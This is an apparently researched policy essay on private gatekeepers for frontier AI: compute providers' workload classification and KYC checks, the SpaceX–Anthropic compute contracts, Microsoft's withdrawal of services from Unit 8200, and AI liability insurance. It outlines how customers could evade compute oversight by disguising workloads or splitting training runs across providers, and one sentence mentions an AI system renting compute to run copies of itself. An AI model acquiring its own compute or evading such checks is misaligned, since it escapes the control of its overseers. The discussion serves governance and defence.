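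Under one proposal, a cloud provider would list the hardware arrangements on which a customer could efficiently train a frontier model, run known jobs on them and record the pattern each kind of job produces. Customers who rented that hardware would have to identify themselves and declare what they were doing. Software would check whether the pattern of their work matched the declaration, and staff would investigate doubtful cases.

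How often the software would be right is less clear. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using data from a set of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues warn that most research of this kind used fairly standardised jobs on a few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are frontier training runs, and its software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the frontier runs but also flag about fifty of the other 990 jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. That many false alarms may be tolerable if an alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it automatically cuts the customer off.

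Customers can also disguise their work, for example by changing how the chips communicate or deliberately leaving some of them partly idle. This wastes computation, and Heim and colleagues suggest that the waste could make many disguises too expensive when a single run costs tens of millions of dollars. The expense would probably deter a developer trying to avoid paperwork, but one that expects to be refused outright might well pay it, because the alternative is having no model at all.

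The software can also make mistakes about honest developers' work. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the computation is inference. As developers do more reinforcement learning, patterns recorded from older training runs become less reliable, and providers have to keep updating them.

Even a perfect classifier would not show whether a model was dangerous. If two developers trained models of the same size on the same hardware, but only one developer removed detailed virology papers from its data, their power consumption, network traffic and invoices could still be identical. The provider also could not tell from such data whether a deployed model was helping students with homework or helping a criminal write malicious software. And a developer can adapt an existing model for a harmful purpose with far less compute than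 the original training took, so the most worrying job might be too small to attract attention.

Confidential computing might narrow this gap. Some chips have a protected area in which a customer can run code that the machine's owner cannot inspect. The chip can produce evidence that a particular program ran, without revealing the rest of the customer's work. A developer might use this to prove to its provider that it ran a given safety test and got a given result. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in ordinary commercial use. The provider would also learn only that the model passed the test, so somebody else would still have to decide whether the test was any good.

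### Counting operations, and hiding the total

Estimating the amount of compute is more straightforward. Take a customer that rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose the customer gets 40% of their maximum output. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, which gives:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

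The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If this customer puts all the computation into one model, it passes the European threshold in less than six days and the Californian one in about 58.

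The provider knows the number of chips, their maximum speed and the rental period from its invoices, but it has to estimate the 40%. At 25%, the same rental would produce 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore distinguish such estimates from those based on measurements, such as readings from counters inside the chips or the flow of data to and from their memory. Measurements are more precise, but a provider may need special access to the customer's machines to take them. Either way, the total is an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may have trained ten smaller models or spent some of the time on failed experiments.

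A customer can hide the total by using more than one provider. It might train for 45 days with one company, then copy the saved weights to a second and train there for the other 45. Each provider would count about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Both could see that the customer had passed the European threshold, but neither would have evidence that the model had passed California's. If the customer split the same run evenly among sixteen providers, each would count less than 10²⁵. The developer's legal duties would not change, since both laws count all the compute used for the model, but no independent company could show that the duties applied.

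Heim and colleagues think it would be hard for a developer to stay below the threshold by splitting training across providers. They argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below it with each. This argument holds for a model far above the threshold but is weak for one only slightly above it, like the model in the example, which two providers could train without either counting 10²⁶ operations.

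Other safeguards are more useful when a customer splits its training between providers. Providers can watch the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer that uses 50,000 chips for 45 days is working at the speed of a frontier developer, even if it then moves to another provider. It could halve the rate each provider sees by using 25,000 chips with each of two providers at the same time, but the two groups of chips would have to exchange updates between distant data centres, which would probably slow the training. Providers could also compare records of their customers' orders, but competitors that share such details may break antitrust law. They would need the government's guidance on what they may share, and perhaps technology that reveals a match without revealing the orders.

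### Know-your-customer checks

These totals are of little use unless the provider knows which customer they belong to. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers adopt know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking. The government would set a threshold in total operations, initially about the number used to train GPT-4, and review it regularly. Providers would have to check customers before they crossed the threshold.

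The customer would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, a general description of what it wanted the compute for, and the names of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who really control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registers, watch for changes in how the customer used the hardware, keep records of whom it served or refused, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim add that the checks could stop an AI system from renting its own compute, for example to run copies of itself, because every customer would have to be a real legal entity.

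A provider can do most of this without looking at the customer's data, and it can act quickly on what it finds. Once a country has exported a chip, it cannot take it back or control who uses it, but a cloud provider can end remote access at any time.

Some of the suggested warning signs would need care, though. One is a request for much more compute than developers typically use for current frontier models, but an ordinary customer starting on the next generation could make the same request. Another is a senior manager's affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern, which might reveal a military connection but would also draw suspicion onto innocent scientists.

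Compute reporting rules could also face the enforcement problems seen in banking. US regulators did not enforce the first bank reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers then became more evasive, and some split large cash transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit, much as a developer might split a training run to stay below a compute threshold. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a compute scheme to be much less burdensome because it would apply to few providers and customers. However, the number of customers above a fixed threshold grows as compute gets cheaper.

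In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, and to report those that trained very large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule included small customers but left out American developers. The reporting duty lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks rested on an older order that remained in force, but the department had not made the rule final by the end of 2025, so the checks were not binding.

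The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department control remote access as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it then needed the Senate's approval. It would affect which foreign customers can use American chips, but would not require cloud providers to check whether American developers are careful.

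California came closer to a domestic scheme with SB 1047, a bill that its legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources promptly.

### SpaceX, Anthropic and a claimed right to take compute back

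Without such laws, a provider's power to refuse an existing customer depends largely on the details of their contract, as a 2026 deal between Anthropic and Elon Musk's company SpaceX shows. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the compute at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX had merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, earlier in the year, so it was renting chips to a competitor. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Verdict reported that Anthropic soon extended the deal to a second site, Colossus II.

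Musk claimed that SpaceX had the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Anthropic's announcement did not mention this right, but it also left out the deal's price, its length and how it could be ended, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The omission therefore does not prove that the right did not exist. SpaceX later argued to the US securities regulator, the SEC, that it did not have to file the agreements themselves, so outsiders had to rely on summaries.

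The first summary of the deal appeared on 20 May in SpaceX's IPO prospectus. According to the passage reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a lower initial rate, and either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gets its headline figure by adding up three years of payments. Eight days later Musk disputed that SpaceX had committed for that long. In CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*, he describes a 180-day lease, after which either side can end it with 90 days' notice. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and would give Anthropic a reasonable way out, but that if compute became very scarce "we might need it back at some point."

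The accounts differ less than they seem to. Under the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, either party could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the deal could end after about 180 days. If nobody ended it, payments would continue until 2029. Read literally, Musk's version would have lasted at least 270 days, because notice could begin only after the first 180. On either reading, Anthropic would pay the full $45 billion only if both sides stayed to the end.

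This ordinary 90-day exit matters more than the claimed clause about harm, because neither party has to give a reason for using it. SpaceX told the SEC that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences." SpaceX could stop supplying Anthropic because it thought Anthropic's model Claude was dangerous, because it wanted the chips for its own model Grok, or because Musk was annoyed, and Anthropic would have no decision to appeal. But 90 days is far too long if a model is already causing serious damage. A right to cut off compute immediately would be useful in an emergency, and the meaning of harm would then matter a great deal.

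Musk's statements show how uncertain that meaning is. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that in February he accused Anthropic's AI of hating several groups, including white people, Asians and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil." NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) reports that by May he had spent time with senior people at the company and said they had impressed him. Someone who thinks biased answers are evil might count them as harm to humanity, while someone else might reserve the phrase for mass deaths. Unless the contract defined harm and named an independent judge, SpaceX would make the first decision, and Anthropic would have to take the dispute to a court or arbitrator. The court or arbitrator would decide what the contract allowed, probably after the service had stopped, and might have no particular expertise in AI safety.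 Members of the public who thought SpaceX had ignored a real danger would normally have no right to challenge the company.

The contracts then grew. Anthropic's own prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed several agreements made and amended since May, worth up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. Payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Either side could still leave on 90 days' ordinary notice, but SpaceX had to wait longer than before to use that right, because neither side could give notice until initial periods ended in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

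In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that Anthropic's compute deal with SpaceX would end by the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but hoped it wouldn't have to, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), which found no report of a cancellation notice. Infobae adds that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly can't be cancelled, except for serious breaches that go uncorrected. Those providers could stop service on safety grounds only if the contract or a law allowed it. If the contract required the developer to keep a certificate, losing it could give the provider such grounds.

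### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft applied a stated policy when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms of service prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company opened a review with an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in a message published on Microsoft's website that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

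Smith wrote that the review had relied on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, and had not looked at the customer's content. It found evidence to support parts of the newspaper's account, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A provider can therefore sometimes enforce a rule about what its services are used for without reading customer data. But Microsoft needed journalists to tell it where to look. An earlier review, which it described in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms.

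The policy identified the forbidden conduct before the dispute arose, so the customer could know what would lead to a refusal, and outsiders could judge whether Microsoft had followed its own rule. Microsoft also withdrew particular services instead of closing every Israeli government account. But Microsoft wrote the rule, investigated the complaint and decided the case itself. The refusal may also have achieved little because, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre in early August, soon after the first story appeared. A frontier training run would be much harder to move than stored recordings, because it needs tens of thousands of available chips at its destination.

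### What it costs to cut off a customer

The damage depends partly on what the customer is doing. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a provider that gives some warning can pause a run without destroying the work, but the developer still pays for the idle chips. For a developer spending $3.1 billion a month, a mistaken pause of all that capacity for one week would waste roughly $700 million. If the provider cuts off inference instead, people who rely on the model lose it immediately, including those with no connection to the alleged violation. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so even a short interruption might make it lose business permanently.

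Moving to another provider takes time and money. PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic between $3 billion and $5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, warns that the SpaceX deal could end before the long-term capacity meant to replace it is ready. The difficulty of switching makes a provider's threat to withdraw compute more effective, but it also makes a wrongful refusal more harmful.

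A provider that cuts off a customer also loses revenue. One customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic. Few companies would give up a third of their revenue over an uncertain safety concern. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily find other uses for the chips because frontier compute was scarce. If so, refusing Anthropic would cost it much less than the revenue figure suggests, at least while the shortage lasts. But SpaceX said this to show that it did not depend on the deal, at a time when Anthropic was paying less than half the later monthly price. It would be harder to find new tenants for the larger amount of capacity.

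Confidentiality makes errors harder to avoid. A provider that checks only invoices and hardware logs protects its customers' secrets but may mistake a harmless job for a dangerous one. If it demands code, data and test results, it can decide better, but it also gains information useful to a rival, and many providers build their own AI models. An outside certifier could examine the sensitive material and tell the provider only what it needs to know, though the developer would then have to trust the certifier instead.

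Heim and colleagues recommend an appeal process, a chance to correct violations, and milder measures than a complete cut-off. These suit a missing document or a disputed compute total, but if a model is breaking into other companies' computers, the provider may have to stop it first and hear the appeal afterwards. A contract or law could allow immediate suspension in such cases, require the provider to give written reasons within a day or two, and send the dispute to someone outside both companies. The developer might still lose a lot of money before it won, so the rules would also have to settle whether the provider owed it compensation. Providers would rarely suspend anyone if they had to pay for every honest mistake, but with no liability at all they could use safety as an excuse to hurt a competitor.

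## Insurers: pricing, conditions and refusal

An insurer influences a developer through the terms on which it agrees to pay for the developer's mistakes. This influence depends on how badly the developer needs the policy and how much of the possible harm the policy covers. The insurer cannot switch off a model, and it often knows less about the model than a certifier would.

### Conditions, inspections and exclusions

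*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the tools an insurer can use. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, but AIUC did not fund the research.

An insurer can make precautions a condition of cover. It might refuse to insure an AI agent, for example, until the developer protects it against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The insurer can also inspect the developer, charge less if it finds good safety practices, and make the developer pay the first part of any loss. After an accident, it can investigate and refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's terms. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

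Trout says that insurance has a net regulatory effect when these efforts prevent more harm than the insurer's cover encourages. Cover can encourage harm through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the accident. If a developer pays the first $5 million of any loss and its insurer pays the next $50 million, the developer has little financial reason to stop a $10 million accident from growing into a $50 million one. The insurer has a strong reason to stop it, but can act only through inspections, conditions or a higher premium next year.

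Exclusions protect the insurer without requiring the developer to take any precautions. An uninsured loss falls to the developer, so it has a reason to be careful if it could afford to pay. If it couldn't, the victims bear the loss.

### Who needs a policy

An insurer's refusal stops a developer only if someone else requires insurance. Many ports, for example, turn away oil tankers without proof of insurance.

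Lenders gave insurers this kind of power after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Insurers had lost $32.5 billion and quickly withdrew terrorism cover or raised its price. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that major construction projects and commercial aviation came to a halt because bank loans often required the cover. The government had to provide subsidised insurance. The lenders' requirement had turned insurers' unwillingness to carry terrorism risk into a barrier even for buildings that insurers had not judged unsafe.

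AI developers already face a mild version of this requirement. According to Trout, business customers practically insist that developers carry general liability and cyber insurance. But these customers mostly want protection against their own losses, so they may accept standard policies that exclude catastrophes. A cloud provider could write a stricter requirement into its contracts, and a legislature could impose one on every developer.

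All such demand depends on legal liability. If a developer isn't liable for the harm it causes, it has nothing to insure, and the insurer has no reason to care how it behaves. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, therefore warns that insurance "likely will not work without liability." Liability for AI is currently uncertain. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that a developer generally has to pay only if the injured person can prove that it neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. There may be no such precaution for new kinds of accident.

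Insurance can also put personal pressure on executives. In late September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal safety controls. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that if staff reported a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer might sometimes use the report to deny directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives from personal liability. This could make executives take reports seriously, but could also make them prefer not to receive any.

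### What a premium reflects

An insurer that expects to pay a loss L with probability p in a given year has to charge roughly

premium ≈ p × L + costs

where the costs include staff, profit and a reward for tying up capital. In this formula L is the loss the insurer would pay, which may be far smaller than the harm done. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The developer has $100 billion to lose, and its insurer has sold it a $50 million policy.

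| Who bears the loss | Most it can lose | Expected loss per year | Yearly value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| The developer | $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| The insurer | $50 million | $50,000 | $25,000 |

A precaution that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would be well worth it for society, but the developer would lose money by paying for it. The developer is judgment-proof against most of the damage, because a court cannot take more than the developer has. The insurance policy hardly changes this, because the insurer would gain only $25,000 a year from the precaution, too little to pay one engineer to check whether the developer had taken it.

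A larger policy gives the insurer more reason to check. Trout estimates that a company could assemble at most $20 billion of commercial cover by combining several very large policies. On the same assumptions, halving the risk would be worth $10 million a year to the insurers together, enough to employ a small team of specialists, though they would still cover only 2% of the damage.

In 2025 Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion claim themselves, while many start-ups would go bankrupt. Some of those start-ups have since grown enormously. For Anthropic, $20 billion is now less than seven months of its expected payments to SpaceX. Trout infers that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages, is not the industry's main problem. However, he chose $20 billion because insurers might be able to cover it, not because it is the likely cost of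 a disaster. Several of the richest developers would also be judgment-proof against the $1 trillion loss in the example.

His other reason is more persuasive. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and doubts that their chief executives would behave much differently. The companies are competing for a market they believe will be immense, and founders of young companies tend to be optimistic. Safety research also helps competitors who did not pay for it. An insurer could correct some of this because it isn't competing for that market, and an insurer that covered all the leading developers would benefit from research that made any of them safer.

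### The market in 2025 and 2026

The AI insurance market is growing, but mostly for ordinary accidents. Many existing business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so an insurer may have to pay for AI losses it never priced. Insurers call this silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risks, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (a *Wall Street Journal* article in *Hindustan Times*, October 2026). Courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy's wording is ambiguous, so insurers have a strong reason to rewrite it.

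Some insurers have started trying to limit their cover for AI. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* adds that another insurer, Mosaic, described the technology as too much of a "black box." In 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and was considering more for AI agents. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that may now use the existing exclusions, but this does not show how many policies contain them.

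In an October letter to leading insurers, the head of broking at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called AI exclusions a "backward step" and said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Brokers therefore pressure insurers to be generous, much as developers can pressure certifiers.

Some companies sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. AIUC combines a written standard for AI agents, an audit against that standard and an insurance policy. Its first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI-generated voices. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that Beazley, an established insurer, is formally responsible for paying claims on AIUC's policy. If AIUC earns a fee on each sale while Beazley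 pays the claims, AIUC has less reason to be strict, unless its own earnings fall when claims rise.

AIUC's design comes closest in this market to a certifier and an insurer working together. But a voice company's customers mostly worry about errors, leaks and fraud, and a policy for those risks is weak evidence of whether anyone could insure a model that might help cause a pandemic. Many other technology companies still buy standard cover with an AI clause added. Their insurers never examine how the model behaves, and base the premium on revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims.

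The leading developers have found much less cover than they want. One report put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, but Semafor notes that sources disputed the figure. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and was to pay part of it from its own funds. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. The head of Testudo, another AI insurance start-up, told the *Journal* that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth." He has an interest in describing a shortage because he sells AI insurance, but the developers say much the same.

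In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, quoted by National Law Review, that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies tend to mention every danger in such warnings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, but this one is still striking from a developer about to sell shares to the public.

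Insurers' prices support the same conclusion. Insurers who spoke to Trout suggested they might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy's limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber cover. If the chance of a full claim were 0.1%, as in the example above, a 6% premium would be sixty times the expected loss. Either insurers think a serious accident is much more likely than that, or they are charging mainly for their uncertainty about the risk.

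### One model, many claims

Insurers normally cope with uncertainty by selling many policies. Suppose 1,000 companies each buy $10 million of cover for failures of their AI systems, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the failures are independent, it would face more than 25 claims less than once in 10,000 years, so $250 million would nearly always cover a year's claims.

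Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and it fails for all of them at once, on average once a century. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the model fails. If it collected $150 million a year in premiums, it would need about 67 years of premiums to cover that loss. This is a correlated loss, and selling more policies to users of the same model makes it larger.

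Real portfolios lie between these extremes, since companies use models in different ways and some can switch quickly when one fails. But most businesses rely on models from a few developers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, compare this with cyber insurance, where an attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud could affect policyholders in every country and industry at once. An insurer that covered both a developer and hundreds of its customers could also face claims from all of them over a single fault.

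Insurers respond by limiting how much coverage they sell, demanding large deductibles and excluding the events they fear most. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These exclusions keep insurers solvent, but they leave uninsured many of the disasters that make people want a gatekeeper over frontier AI.

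### What cars, factories and cyberattacks show

Advocates of using insurers as private regulators can cite many historical precedents. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an article in Transformer by AIUC's founders, begins with Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in 1752, which encouraged people in fast-growing Philadelphia to build in brick. A fire-resistant house also protects the house next door, a benefit that its owner has no financial reason to consider but a company insuring the whole street does.

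In his 2026 essay, Trout adds the examples of cars and factories. American car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags, and deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century. In the 1910s, new laws made employers clearly liable for injuries at work. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945.

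Accidents became rarer while insurers were active, but these figures don't measure how much of the improvement was due to insurers. Roads, medicine and traffic laws also improved, and factories replaced much of their machinery. Both industries also gave insurers a steady supply of similar accidents to learn from. An insurer can compare thousands of crashes with and without airbags, but it will have no such record of AI-assisted pandemics.

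Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity policy scholar at Tufts University, think cyber insurance is a better guide. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which precautions worked and reward companies for adopting them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but insurers never offered those rewards.

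Cyber insurers lacked data because companies hid many attacks, and the data they had soon went out of date as attackers changed their methods. Insurers judged a customer's security by long questionnaires, which might show that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second check, such as a code, when someone logs in) but miss that it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. A more thorough inspection would have annoyed customers and sent them to a competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security usually paid no less for insurance. In 2019 and 2020, a surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, forced insurers to double or triple many premiums.

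To reduce legal costs, some insurers supplied lawyers who discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong in an attack, because victims might use the report in court. This made the next attack harder to prevent. A developer's insurer could do the same after an AI accident.

Trout accepts much of this but thinks cyber insurers have learned. They now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers that already hold much of the information, and they have agreed on a few basic precautions to require. He also notes that in 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, claims came to only 32.4% of cyber insurers' premiums. He attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 largely to the pandemic, which sent millions of people to work from home on poorly protected computers.

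Insurers' profits are weak evidence of safety, though, because an insurer that charges enough and excludes the worst losses can make money while attacks become more common. Trout himself says that profitable cyber insurance shows little about whether insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones, which a gatekeeper must be able to do. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes the same problem with AI, where insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature and still did not solve that problem.

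His fallback argument is that even crude prices help. A premium that rises with a developer's size or the scale of its operations makes expansion more expensive, even if it doesn't reflect how carefully the developer expands. This works only if the premium is large enough for the developer to notice. A $50 million policy priced at 10% of its limit would cost $5 million a year, an amount Anthropic is expected to pay SpaceX in little more than an hour.

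Conditions of cover look more promising than discounts. An insurer can require a developer to isolate dangerous tests from the internet without knowing whether the developer's risk is 0.1% or 0.2%. But it must know which conditions work, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that anyone does yet. A good certifier could supply that knowledge. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer direct regulation, starting with compulsory reports of AI incidents, and they praise California's SB 53 for taking this approach. Trout also wants such reporting, because insurers could use the data too.

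### Making cover compulsory

Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to certifiers whom developers choose and pay. A developer can also shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer expects to pay more in claims as a result.

Ordinary liability insurance pays first, and the developer pays whatever exceeds the limit. According to Trout, Weil would prefer the policy to pay only after the developer had used up all its own assets. A developer with $100 billion and a $20 billion policy would then pay the whole cost of a $60 billion accident itself, so insurance would not make it less careful. In a $1 trillion disaster, victims would receive $120 billion, compared with $100 billion without insurance. The insurer would concentrate on accidents that could ruin the developer, since it would not pay for smaller ones. However, victims might have to wait through a long bankruptcy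 unless the insurer paid early and recovered the money later.

That still leaves $880 billion uncovered. Noema's essay accepts that a catastrophe could exceed any plausible policy, and proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If a smaller accident revealed that a developer had been risking a disaster, the court could make it pay for the larger risk as well. But the damages can quickly become too large to be practical. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has a 1% chance each year of such an accident. To make it face the full expected loss of $1 billion a year, the court would have to award $100 billion, which is everything the developer owns. If such accidents were ten times as likely, $10 billion would be enough. Punitive damages therefore work best for disasters that are likely to be preceded by smaller, revealing accidents.

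*Insuring Emerging Risks* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, also proposes widening liability. It recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, which means injured people would not have to prove carelessness. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, in an abstract reproduced by LexBlog, objects that many injured people already have health or other insurance. If companies also had to insure the same injuries, they would pass on the cost in higher prices, and the public would pay for cover twice. His objection is much weaker for catastrophes, since few people have insurance that would pay for one.

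The effect of the requirement would depend heavily on how lawmakers wrote it. Trout warns against making many companies buy perhaps $100 million of cover for every kind of AI harm. Insurers would compete on price and exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurance companies they own. A captive moves money within the same business, so it brings in no outside judgment.

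He would instead require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from financially strong insurers that they do not own. The aim is more to make somebody study these risks seriously than to compensate victims. On the illustrative numbers, a 0.1% annual risk on $2 billion of cover gives an expected loss of $2 million a year, so halving the risk would save the insurer only $1 million a year. The insurer would invest much more if it thought accidents were as likely as the prices quoted to Trout suggest. A 6% to 10% premium on $2 billion would bring in $120 million to $200 million a year from each developer, enough to pay for a great deal of expertise.

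Insurers might not currently sell the cover that the law would require. Trout expects them to stop offering it somewhere above $500 million, and a requirement that no developer could meet would stop them all. Insurers may refuse because they lack capital or data, and a refusal for those reasons would treat careful and reckless developers alike. Some people would still welcome the result because they believe nobody should build what nobody will insure. But it would amount to a moratorium, and lawmakers who want one should choose it openly.

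Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Developers would pay premiums according to their risk and share any surplus, so each would have a reason to stop the others causing losses. They could also lend the mutual their engineers, who have the expertise insurers lack. If developers refused to form a mutual, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge them more.

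Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes linking developers more closely through shared residual liability, under which the others would have to contribute if one firm caused a disaster it could not pay for. This could lead them to monitor one another and form mutuals, as many large American law firms have done (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). It might also persuade a cautious developer to share a safety technique with a reckless rival, because the cautious developer might have to help pay for the rival's accident. But a few developers might all prefer low premiums and easy conditions, with no outsider to object.

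### Who pays above the limit

When losses exceed what private insurance covers, the victims usually look to the government. Some industry officials have called for a formal federal backstop for AI liability. Cyber insurers have asked for one too.

A free backstop would weaken the incentive insurance is supposed to create. If the government promised to pay everything above $20 billion in the $1 trillion example, it would take on an expected cost of $980 million a year, and the developer would have no financial reason to reduce it. Trout (2024) therefore proposes charging for the promise. Any developer training a model above a certain level of effective compute (the number of operations, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with the estimated risk and help fund safety research.

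Cloud providers' records could help the government check how much compute developers use, but two developers might pay the same fee while taking very different precautions. Officials would also have to estimate the risk, p. If they charged for a risk of 0.01% when the true risk was 0.1%, developers would pay $98 million for a promise worth $980 million, and the programme would subsidise the danger it was meant to discourage.

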